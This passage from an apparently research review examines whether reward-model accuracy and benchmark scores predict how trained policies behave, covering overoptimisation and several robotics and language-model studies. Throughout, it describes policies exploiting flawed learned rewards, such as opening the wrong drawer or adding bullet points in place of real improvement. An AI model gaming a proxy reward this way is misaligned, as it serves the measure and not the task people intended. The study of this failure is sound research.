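The test pairs were unlikely to reveal either fault because they came from 60 more trajectories made in the same way. The training set was also less varied than its size suggests. Its 52,326 pairs are exactly the number that 324 trajectories can form, so the reward model was probably trained on only 324 different trajectories.

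Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that make the problem worse. In Reacher, performance improved almost steadily as they removed inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds. Errors in the preference labels did a lot of damage that validation accuracy didn't reflect. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Missing inputs did even more damage. In one version of the feeding task, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant inputs, but 4% when its inputs left out the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Policies with the same missing inputs succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

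All these comparisons came from a fixed set of trajectories. If the researchers had collected new comparisons during policy training, these would have included clips of the spinning arm, and the labels could have corrected the reward model. Tien and colleagues suggest that repeatedly collecting comparisons this way may help. But the HalfCheetah results suggest that clips from an already good policy may leave the reward model with too little data on bad behaviour.

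### Looking inside the reward model

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) inspected reward models directly with two techniques. A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the score most. A counterfactual input is a made-up situation used to test a guess about how the model works.

In one grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The reward model received images from before and after each move, and a saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave 1 whenever no goal block was visible, as happens when the agent stands on the only one. When they removed the goal from the images, the model's score was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When there were two goals and the agent covered one, the score was close to 0.

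Michaud and colleagues then trained policies on this reward in the original grid and in a grid with two goals. In both, the policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The scores in the second grid were wrong, but standing on a goal still scored slightly higher than standing elsewhere, which was enough to train a good policy. Inspecting the reward had therefore revealed a false positive that did not show up when policies were trained in two environments. They point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on this reward would go straight to it.

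Inspection was less useful for predicting what a policy would do. Saliency maps showed that the reward model relied on the score display in the Atari game Seaquest and mainly on the ball in Breakout. As expected from the maps, hiding the display made the Seaquest rewards much noisier and left the Breakout rewards unchanged. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies with and without the display, always using reward models that had been trained with the display visible.

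| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The learned Seaquest reward did better relative to the true reward once the feature it relied on was removed. A saliency map does not distinguish harmless changes in the score, such as a rescaling, from changes that can completely alter the best policy, such as a swap of the top two states.

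Researchers still inspect reward models without training policies on them. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether vision-language models used as rewards for robots change their scores for the same trajectory when someone rewords the instruction.

### Recent tests on robots

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found a much closer link between accuracy and behaviour than Tien and colleagues did. They trained vision-language models to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5, saving them at several stages. They measured each model's average error on held-out episodes, then used it to fine-tune policies on three simulated tasks. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83. But the reward models ranged from an untrained base model to fully trained ones, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy can separate two good models.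 The policies had also already learned from demonstrations, so they were less likely than a random policy to produce behaviour the reward model wasn't trained on.

A rising success rate can also hide a fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot the task of opening the middle one of several drawers. They took a policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned one copy on Robometer, a learned reward model that scores camera images, and another on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They tested the resulting policies in simulation and on a real robot arm, with 120 real trials for each row below.

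| Policy | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned on task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Success rates alone would have shown a 10-point improvement in simulation and missed the extra wrong-drawer failures. Only the control policies show that the reward caused those failures, rather than fine-tuning in general. The largest reward model from Lee and colleagues had the same fault, and training on it raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

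Luo and colleagues explain the result by looking at what the policy did before fine-tuning. In most failed attempts, it barely moved anything and scored low, so the average Robometer score over all attempts was 0.32. Attempts that opened the right drawer averaged 0.64, and those that opened the wrong one averaged 0.61. Light optimisation makes any outcome that scores above average more common, so both became more common.

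This gives a check that doesn't require training. A researcher runs the starting policy, labels the wrong-object failures, and checks whether they score higher than the attempts they would replace. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It took at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it covers only failures that someone has thought to label, whereas training can reveal new ones, like the spinning arm.

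Neither robotics paper ran a strict retraining test, because neither started its policies from random weights. Doing so may be impractical for a large robot policy, and few people would use the reward that way. Luo and colleagues came close by starting some runs from a policy that had never trained on a learned reward. *IR³* (2026) does much the same with language models. It trains a new policy from the original starting model, because a high correlation between the learned and true rewards doesn't guarantee that policies will train similarly on both.

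*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze the reward model and continued training the same policy. The policy did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, but collapsed in another. Because it had already been training before the freeze, its good results don't show that the reward model could train a policy from scratch.

### What a sound test should report

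Three seeds are often too few. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), which tests rewards found by automated search rather than learned from preferences, used 20 seeds per reward. On a task held out from the search, policies trained on the searched reward succeeded in 4 of 20 runs, and those trained on three comparison rewards never succeeded. If the true success rate is 20%, three runs will all fail about half the time, and the searched reward would look no better than the others. A study of a learned reward also needs to repeat the reward learning, because policies trained on the same reward are all affected by its errors. McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards and trained five policies on each. Individual results should appear alongside the average. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) plots every seed for its language models, including some that had gone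 too far wrong for the methods under test to recover.

A study should include a control policy trained on the true reward for every environment. When Michaud and colleagues hid the Seaquest score, the policy trained on the learned reward fell from 712 to 540, but the control policy also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the first drop alone doesn't show that the learned reward failed. The study should also report the learned reward that both policies earn, so that readers can tell a bad reward from a failed optimiser.

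The study should also report which weights each policy started from and whether it was used in learning the reward. At least some policies should be new, starting from random weights or, for a large model, from a version that has never been trained on a learned reward.

Finally, the study should retrain in a changed environment, and the kind of change determines which mistakes it can reveal. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in the maze, and *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) describes retraining policies from scratch after changing the mass of a simulated robot's body. Changing the mass tests whether the reward still works when the robot moves differently, but it wouldn't reveal that a model has learned the ranking A over C over B, because the robot could still reach A. To find that mistake, the researcher has to block the way to A and see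 where the robot goes.

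## Do benchmark scores for language reward models predict the trained model?

Benchmark scores only roughly predict how well the trained model will perform. They are a fairly good guide to best-of-n results but a poorer guide to the results of reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they can be used to rule out a bad reward model but often not to pick the best of several decent ones.

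Developers rely on benchmark scores because there are no true weights or true reward to compare a language reward model with, and training a language model on every candidate reward model takes a lot of time and computation. For a benchmark, the reward model only has to score a fixed set of prompts and answers.

### How a benchmark works

The simplest kind of benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the better of two fixed answers higher. *RewardBench* (2024), the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, works this way. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, such as working code and code with a bug, so random guessing would score 50%.

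*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by setting one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% of items right. A reward model with an 80% chance of scoring the correct answer above each wrong one would get only 51% right if its mistakes were independent. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, which leaves more room to tell strong models apart.

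RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties area has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. In the other five areas, only the order of the scores matters.

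A benchmark can also use best-of-n on tasks where a program can check the answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model on a learned reward.) They collected 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts and checked each response, for instance by running unit tests on code. They then measured how often the reward model's highest-scoring response among n was correct, as n rose from 1 to 32. If half the responses are correct, a reward model that scores at random picks a correct one 50% of the time at any n, while a perfect one approaches 100% as n grows. On one set of programming tasks, accuracy for many reward models rose and then fell as n increased, because larger samples were more likely to include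 a wrong response with a very high score.

### Ten reward models and ninety comparisons

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy predicts how well the trained policy performs, using an artificial setting in which they could measure the loss. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as learned ones, which gave 90 comparisons.

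They optimised the same starting policy in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the policy, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each comparison, they calculated

share of the gain kept = gold-score gain from optimising the learned reward / gold-score gain from optimising the gold reward

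If optimising the gold reward model raises the gold score by 10 and optimising the learned one raises it by 7, the result is 0.7.

Accuracy on the RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. Reward models with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality, though "weak" seems harsh for 0.75. Choosing the most accurate reward model was also an unreliable way to get the best policy. To measure this, they averaged 1 divided by the rank of the policy trained on the most accurate reward model. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second, and under PPO it was 0.52.

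Even these figures probably overstate how well benchmark scores predict the trained model when choosing between real reward models. The ten models shared a base model and a dataset and differed only in the number of random label errors. Real reward models also differ in their systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers, and these faults can be very different in two models with the same accuracy.

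Wen and colleagues also looked for test pairs that would predict the outcome better. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one under best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one under PPO. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further towards responses that rank high under the gold reward model, so the reward model's ordering of good responses matters more. In most benchmark pairs, one response contains an outright mistake, so they mainly test whether a reward model can reject bad answers.

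Matching the benchmark's prompts to the policy's task helped prediction under best-of-n but not reliably under PPO. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, but only at 0.15 with PPO results on maths. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO training. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation slightly, from 0.64 to at most 0.69, but this advantage disappeared when the budget for human comparisons was fixed.

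### Nine policies judged by the public

Frick and colleagues used human judgments instead of a gold reward model. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

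The training method was DPO (direct preference optimisation), which adjusts a policy using pairs of better and worse responses, without a numerical reward. The untrained policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the better response in a pair was the one it scored highest, and the worse one was drawn at random from the lower-scoring responses.

Five of the nine policies scored higher with voters than the untrained model, which had an Arena score of 1178. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, too close to 1178 to count as a real decline. The best policy scored 1216. If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, it would beat the worst policy in about 56% of comparisons.

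Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. The largest of the nine, with 340 billion parameters, produced the policy with the lowest score. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model was more accurate on checkable tasks than the 7-billion-parameter version (63% against 60%), but its policy scored 1173 with voters, compared with 1204 for the smaller model's policy.

RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the votes. Accuracy on PPE's own set of 16,038 human preferences predicted the votes best, with a correlation of about 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models correctly overall had almost no predictive value. A reward model can get that ranking right on average and still misjudge many of the individual responses that training relies on. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories also predicted the votes better than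 its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

These correlations come from only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measure and category, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate. The benchmark's 16,038 preferences came from the same website as the votes used in the final test. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to please that website's users, but the benchmark may predict less for a medical or legal assistant.

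### Where higher scores stop helping

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models. For best-of-n, they used each of 113 reward models to pick among 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on tasks including maths, code and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tasks was 0.87.

They then trained the same language model with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

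Some reward models with top benchmark scores fell well below this level. Two kinds of mismatch accounted for the drop:

- The reward model and the policy had different starting models. For example, Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu policy on a reward model built from Llama Instruct. Both descend from the same base model, but they had different later training. This had the largest effect.
- The reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used for PPO.

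Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't remove the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's model instead of downloading the reward model. This advice is sensible, but developers who follow it will use a different reward model from the one whose score was published.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a similar limit on the original RewardBench. Scores generally tracked reward model quality, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness. The report attributes this to most scores already being above 90, so that further gains meant little. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the learned reward by making responses longer, while training with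 the 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. Training a policy shows this difference directly, but ranking accuracy may not reflect it.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Judge of the policy | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, differing only in label errors | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO, no KL penalty | Another reward model | 0.61 |
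| Frick and colleagues | 9, all popular and high-scoring | DPO | 12,190 public votes | About 0.77 on PPE, negative on RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | 113, from weak to strong | Best-of-n | Standard tasks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO with a KL penalty | Standard tasks | Flat from 49.8 to 68.5, lower with a mismatch |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reward models. A high correlation is easy to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, as did the robotics reward models that Lee and colleagues tested. Frick and colleagues chose nine strong models because they would be the hardest to tell apart. On such a set, a benchmark can correlate negatively with the results of training even if it would correctly give a much worse model a low score.

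The optimiser matters even more. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, since it keeps the top response whether it wins by 0.01 or by 10. Frick and colleagues' version of DPO also used only the order. Ranking accuracy measures order, so it has a good chance of predicting the results of both. PPO uses the size of the scores, and it samples new responses as the policy changes, so the reward model must also score responses that no benchmark contains.

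*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows this difference in one experiment. Three kinds of reward model, including the ordinary Bradley–Terry kind, did about equally well under best-of-n with the same prompts and gold reward model. Under PPO, the policies trained on two of them quickly got worse.

A study's reporting method can also hide differences between reward models. Malik and colleagues tried various training settings and reported the best version of the policy saved during training. A reward model whose policy improved and then collapsed could therefore look as good as one whose policy kept its gains. Their flat range shows that many reward models can produce a good policy if training stops at the right moment, but not that they are equally safe to train on for longer.

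### Perfect rankings can teach slowly

The size of the scores matters even when their order is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the responses a policy is likely to give:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)², over the policy's own responses

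Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C to a prompt with equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. One reward model ranks them perfectly but scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Another puts B and C in the wrong order and scores them 1, −1 and 0, so it gets only two of the three pairs right. Each answer has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability. A simple policy-gradient step changes each logit by

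probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

| Answer | True reward | Score, accurate model | Probability after one step | Score, less accurate model | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.334 | 1 | 0.448 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.333 | −1 | 0.230 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0.332 | 0 | 0.321 |

The step raises the policy's average true reward from 0 to 0.002 with the accurate model and to 0.127 with the less accurate one. The reward variances are about 0.00007 and 0.67, respectively.

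In this example, the developer could fix the problem by multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling doesn't help if the scores differ mainly on answers the policy rarely writes. Suppose the accurate model also gives −1 to a string of gibberish that the policy almost never writes. Its scores now cover a wide range, but those for the three answers the policy does write are still only 0.01 apart.

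Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast, provided the inaccurate one scores a single good answer much higher than everything else. The second proof uses a simplified policy that has a separate logit for every possible response.

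They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, a method related to PPO that takes less compute. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward model. Five learned reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. A sixth was the gold model with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order. The table shows three of the five, the squeezed model and the gold model.

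| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on the policy's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None on the policy's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold model. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

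After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on other responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of models, since the squeezed model is both perfectly accurate and slow by design, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively. They also tested four public reward models. Training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

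Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model can differ from one policy to another, as it did in the experiments with public reward models. No single leaderboard can therefore rank reward models correctly for every policy, even if it measures accuracy perfectly.

The table above also helps explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Wen and colleagues found that testing accuracy on the policy's own responses was not consistently better than testing it on other responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, however, reward models that were accurate only on other responses worked poorly when used for training. Random label errors in the first study probably reduced accuracy on all responses by a similar amount, so the source of the test responses made little difference. In the second study, the reward models were trained on different kinds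 of responses, and those that were more accurate on the policy's own responses were less accurate on others. Public reward models are also trained on different collections of responses, so a developer choosing among them is closer to the second case.

### Which mistakes do harm?

The less accurate reward model in the three-answer example ranked B and C in the wrong order, but this did no harm because both lost probability to A. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between reward model mistakes that are harmful, those that are harmless, and those that speed up learning.

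A very high score for a bad answer is harmful because the policy will learn to give that answer. A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average score, because the policy moves away from the answer anyway. A wrong score also does little harm if the policy almost never gives the answer.

The helpful mistakes involve mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the update rule above, the mediocre answer's logit grows by 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 and the best answer's by only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy soon almost always gives the mediocre answer and can keep doing so for a very long time. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, that answer's logit falls slightly, the best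 answer's still rises, and the policy goes directly to the best answer.

Shang and colleagues turned this into harm-aware accuracy. It counts an item as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy's own responses score 0.5 on average, and the reward model gives 0.1 to the preferred answer and 0.3 to the rejected one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because both scores are below the policy's average and training wouldn't push the policy toward either answer. If the rejected answer scored 0.7, both measures would count a mistake.

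They tested the measure by training four language models on 13 reward models each, with three runs per combination. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more strongly with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the best available gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. The pattern was similar with other prompts, another gold reward model, and a GPT model as the judge of responses. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

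The correlation Shang and colleagues found stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was sometimes negative. This is much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found with PPO, even though Shang and colleagues chose reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Mismatched starting models may explain part of the difference. The four language models come from three families, so no reward model can share a starting model with all of them.

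Harm-aware accuracy also has a weakness. It does not penalize a reward model for scoring a preferred answer below the policy's average, even if that answer is the best available and the policy will learn to avoid it. A reward model that scored every test answer below the policy's average would get 100%, however it ranked them. The measure therefore works best when the test answers are about as good as the policy's own.

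### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Some recent reward models are language models that write an assessment of two answers before naming the better one. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. They trained a copy of the same policy with each model. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks while the other collapsed.

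They then checked how often a correct verdict came with a wrong reason, for example when a model chose the kinder reply to an upset user because it had bullet points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

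The "wrong reasons" columns show the share of each model's correct verdicts that it reached for the wrong reasons. RRM-32B, the model whose policy collapsed, had the higher share on all three benchmarks. A policy trained on a model that rewards bullet points can learn to add bullet points instead of becoming kinder.

Training a reward model only to give correct verdicts can make it give wrong reasons more often. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only for a correct verdict with a correct reason, accuracy rose to 76.3% and the share of wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. They report that policies did consistently better when trained on reward models that had been rewarded for both.

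Lai and colleagues' measure may be biased, because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini-3-Pro also had the lowest share of wrong reasons of any model tested, at 1.7% on RewardBench 2. Lai and colleagues checked its judgments against human annotators', but the measure may still favour models whose explanations resemble Gemini's. The reason a model writes may also not be what led to its verdict. The comparison of Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B shows that equal accuracy can be followed by very different training results, but two reward models are too few to show how often this happens.

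*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the benchmark more like the task by pairing two answers of good general quality, where the chosen one meets a particular user's stated needs and the rejected one ignores them. The best reward model scored 75.94% in its strongest area. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than scores on earlier benchmarks do.

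Some of that advantage comes from using the same kind of user-specific criteria to build the answer pairs and to judge the trained policies. An earlier benchmark of general quality had little chance of predicting those judgments. That overlap is a good reason for a developer who wants a personal assistant to use the new benchmark, but it doesn't make accuracy a better predictor of training results in general.

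## Why can an accurate reward model fail under optimisation, and how much can it bear?

A reward model can rank almost every pair of responses correctly and still be dangerous to optimise, because a search for the highest score tends to find the model's worst mistake. Suppose a policy has 1,000 possible responses to a prompt, all equally likely, with true rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 999 of them exactly right but gives the worst one the highest score, just above 1.

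The model misranks only the 999 pairs, out of 499,500, that contain the worst response, so its ranking accuracy is 99.8%. The correlation between learned and true rewards is 0.994. A test of 500 random pairs has a 37% chance of leaving out the worst response, in which case the model would get a perfect score.

| Search | Chance of returning the worst response | Average true reward | KL divergence from the starting policy |
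|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Best-of-32 | 3.2% | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| Best-of-1000 | 63% | 0.37 | 5.9 |
| Full optimisation | 100% | 0 | 6.9 |

The average learned reward rises in every row, but the true reward peaks at about best-of-32 and then falls, which is called overoptimisation. The accuracy test weights each mistake by its frequency in the test data, and optimisation changes those frequencies. Here, a response that makes up 0.1% of the data ends up as 100% of the output.

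A simple inequality limits the damage. Call the learned reward minus the true reward the error, and divide each response's new probability by its old one to get its probability ratio. Then

growth in the average error ≤ standard deviation of the errors × standard deviation of the probability ratios

with both standard deviations taken over the starting policy's responses. In the example, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.032. Best-of-16 gives ratios with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the average error can grow by at most about 0.09. Under full optimisation, one ratio is 1,000 and the rest are 0, for a standard deviation of 31.6. The limit is then 1, and the average error does grow by 1. How much optimisation a reward model can bear therefore depends on both the size of its errors and how far the policy concentrates on a few responses.

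### Weights that converge and a policy that fails

More data doesn't necessarily prevent this failure. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a linear reward fitted to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. It shows that the estimated weights converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But it also proves that in one problem with only four actions, always taking the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however many comparisons there are.

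Both results can hold because of how Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the weights:

error = √(average over the comparisons of (predicted reward difference − true reward difference)²)

A mistake about something that rarely appears in the data hardly affects this average. For example, suppose a dataset has 9,999 comparisons of A with B and one of C with B. In true value, A is 1 better than B and C is 1 worse. C has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it does, the fit gives C the highest score allowed, say 4 above B. The predicted difference between C and B is then wrong by 5, but this affects only one comparison in 10,000, so the measured error can be as low as 0.05. A policy that maximises the score will choose C and lose 2 points compared with choosing A. If a larger dataset still contains C only once, the measured error shrinks but the loss stays the same.

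This doesn't contradict the earlier regret bound for linear rewards, because that bound uses the ordinary distance between the weight vectors, which remains large here.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic method. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any weight vector reasonably consistent with the comparisons, then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. In the example, A won about 73% of nearly 10,000 comparisons, so its lead over B can't plausibly be much less than 0.95. C's single win is weak evidence, since C would win about one time in 20 even if its reward were 3 lower than B's. The method therefore scores A at 0.95 and C at −3 relative to B, and chooses A.

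The guarantee for this method has roughly the form

regret ≤ constant × √(number of features / number of comparisons) × coverage term

The coverage term is small when the dataset has many comparisons that are relevant to what the best policy does, and very large when it has almost none. The data need to cover only the best policy, not every policy. If C had been the best response, the pessimistic policy would still have chosen A, because one comparison isn't enough evidence that C is good. But the bound also holds if the best policy is replaced by any other, so the method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when coverage is good, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

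Finding the lowest value across all plausible weights is practical for a linear reward but not for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty used for InstructGPT has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near responses that the training data cover.

### Can a KL penalty replace pessimism?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner can do without pessimism. This looks like the opposite of the result by Zhu and colleagues, but the two papers analyse different policies. The one that fails in the earlier paper puts all its probability on the highest-scoring action. Wu and colleagues use "greedy" for a policy that takes the fitted reward at face value but still pays a KL penalty. That policy is

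new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × learned reward)

A larger η means a weaker penalty and heavier optimisation. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(η), which is 2.7 when η is 1. The policy therefore can't concentrate on a single mistake, and the reward model only has to be accurate on average over the starting policy's responses.

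The KL penalty explains the difference between the papers, but it protects the policy only while η is small. Suppose a reward model scores the worst of 1,000 equally likely responses at 1 and the others close to 0. The worst response's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.27% when η is 1, and to 96% when η is 10.

The number of comparisons that the proof requires grows in the same way. It is proportional to η × exp(2η), so raising η from 1 to 10 multiplies it by more than 600 million. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six actions and an η of 1, collecting new comparisons during learning. Using the estimates directly did nearly as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertain actions, but the simulations don't show what happens under heavy optimisation.

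The penalty also changes what counts as success. Wu and colleagues measure how close a policy comes to maximising true reward minus the KL penalty, whereas Zhu and colleagues measure true reward alone. If the reward model in the 1,000-response example were perfect, the best policy with an η of 1 would raise the average true reward only from 0.50 to 0.58, so a learner could match that policy exactly and still be far from the best response.

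Two of the other assumptions matter in practice. One is that the data cover the starting policy's responses. Wu and colleagues measure this by the largest ratio between how often the starting policy produces a pair of responses and how often the dataset contains it. Any real dataset omits nearly all of a language model's possible responses, so this ratio would be infinite if calculated from the dataset's own frequencies. The guarantee is useful only if the ratio uses the distribution from which the pairs were drawn. The ratio then equals 1 when the pairs come from the starting policy.

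The other assumption is that the learner can fit the true reward. If it can, enough data will correct any mistake on responses that the starting policy gives. A reward model too simple to represent the true reward will make mistakes somewhere no matter how much data it has.

### Correlation under the old policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define this problem in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a chosen base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned.

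One of their examples is a traffic controller meant to shorten commutes, with average speed as the proxy. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a sensible reward. The policy they describe as reward hacking does worse on the true reward than typical human driving. The correlation came from the way people drive, and an optimised controller doesn't have to preserve it. The controller might raise the average speed on a motorway by making other cars wait to join.

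By this definition, overoptimisation isn't always reward hacking. In the 1,000-response example, best-of-100 is past the peak and loses a little of the possible gain, but its average true reward of 0.90 is still well above the starting policy's 0.50. The true reward for best-of-1000 is 0.37, which is worse than not optimising at all.

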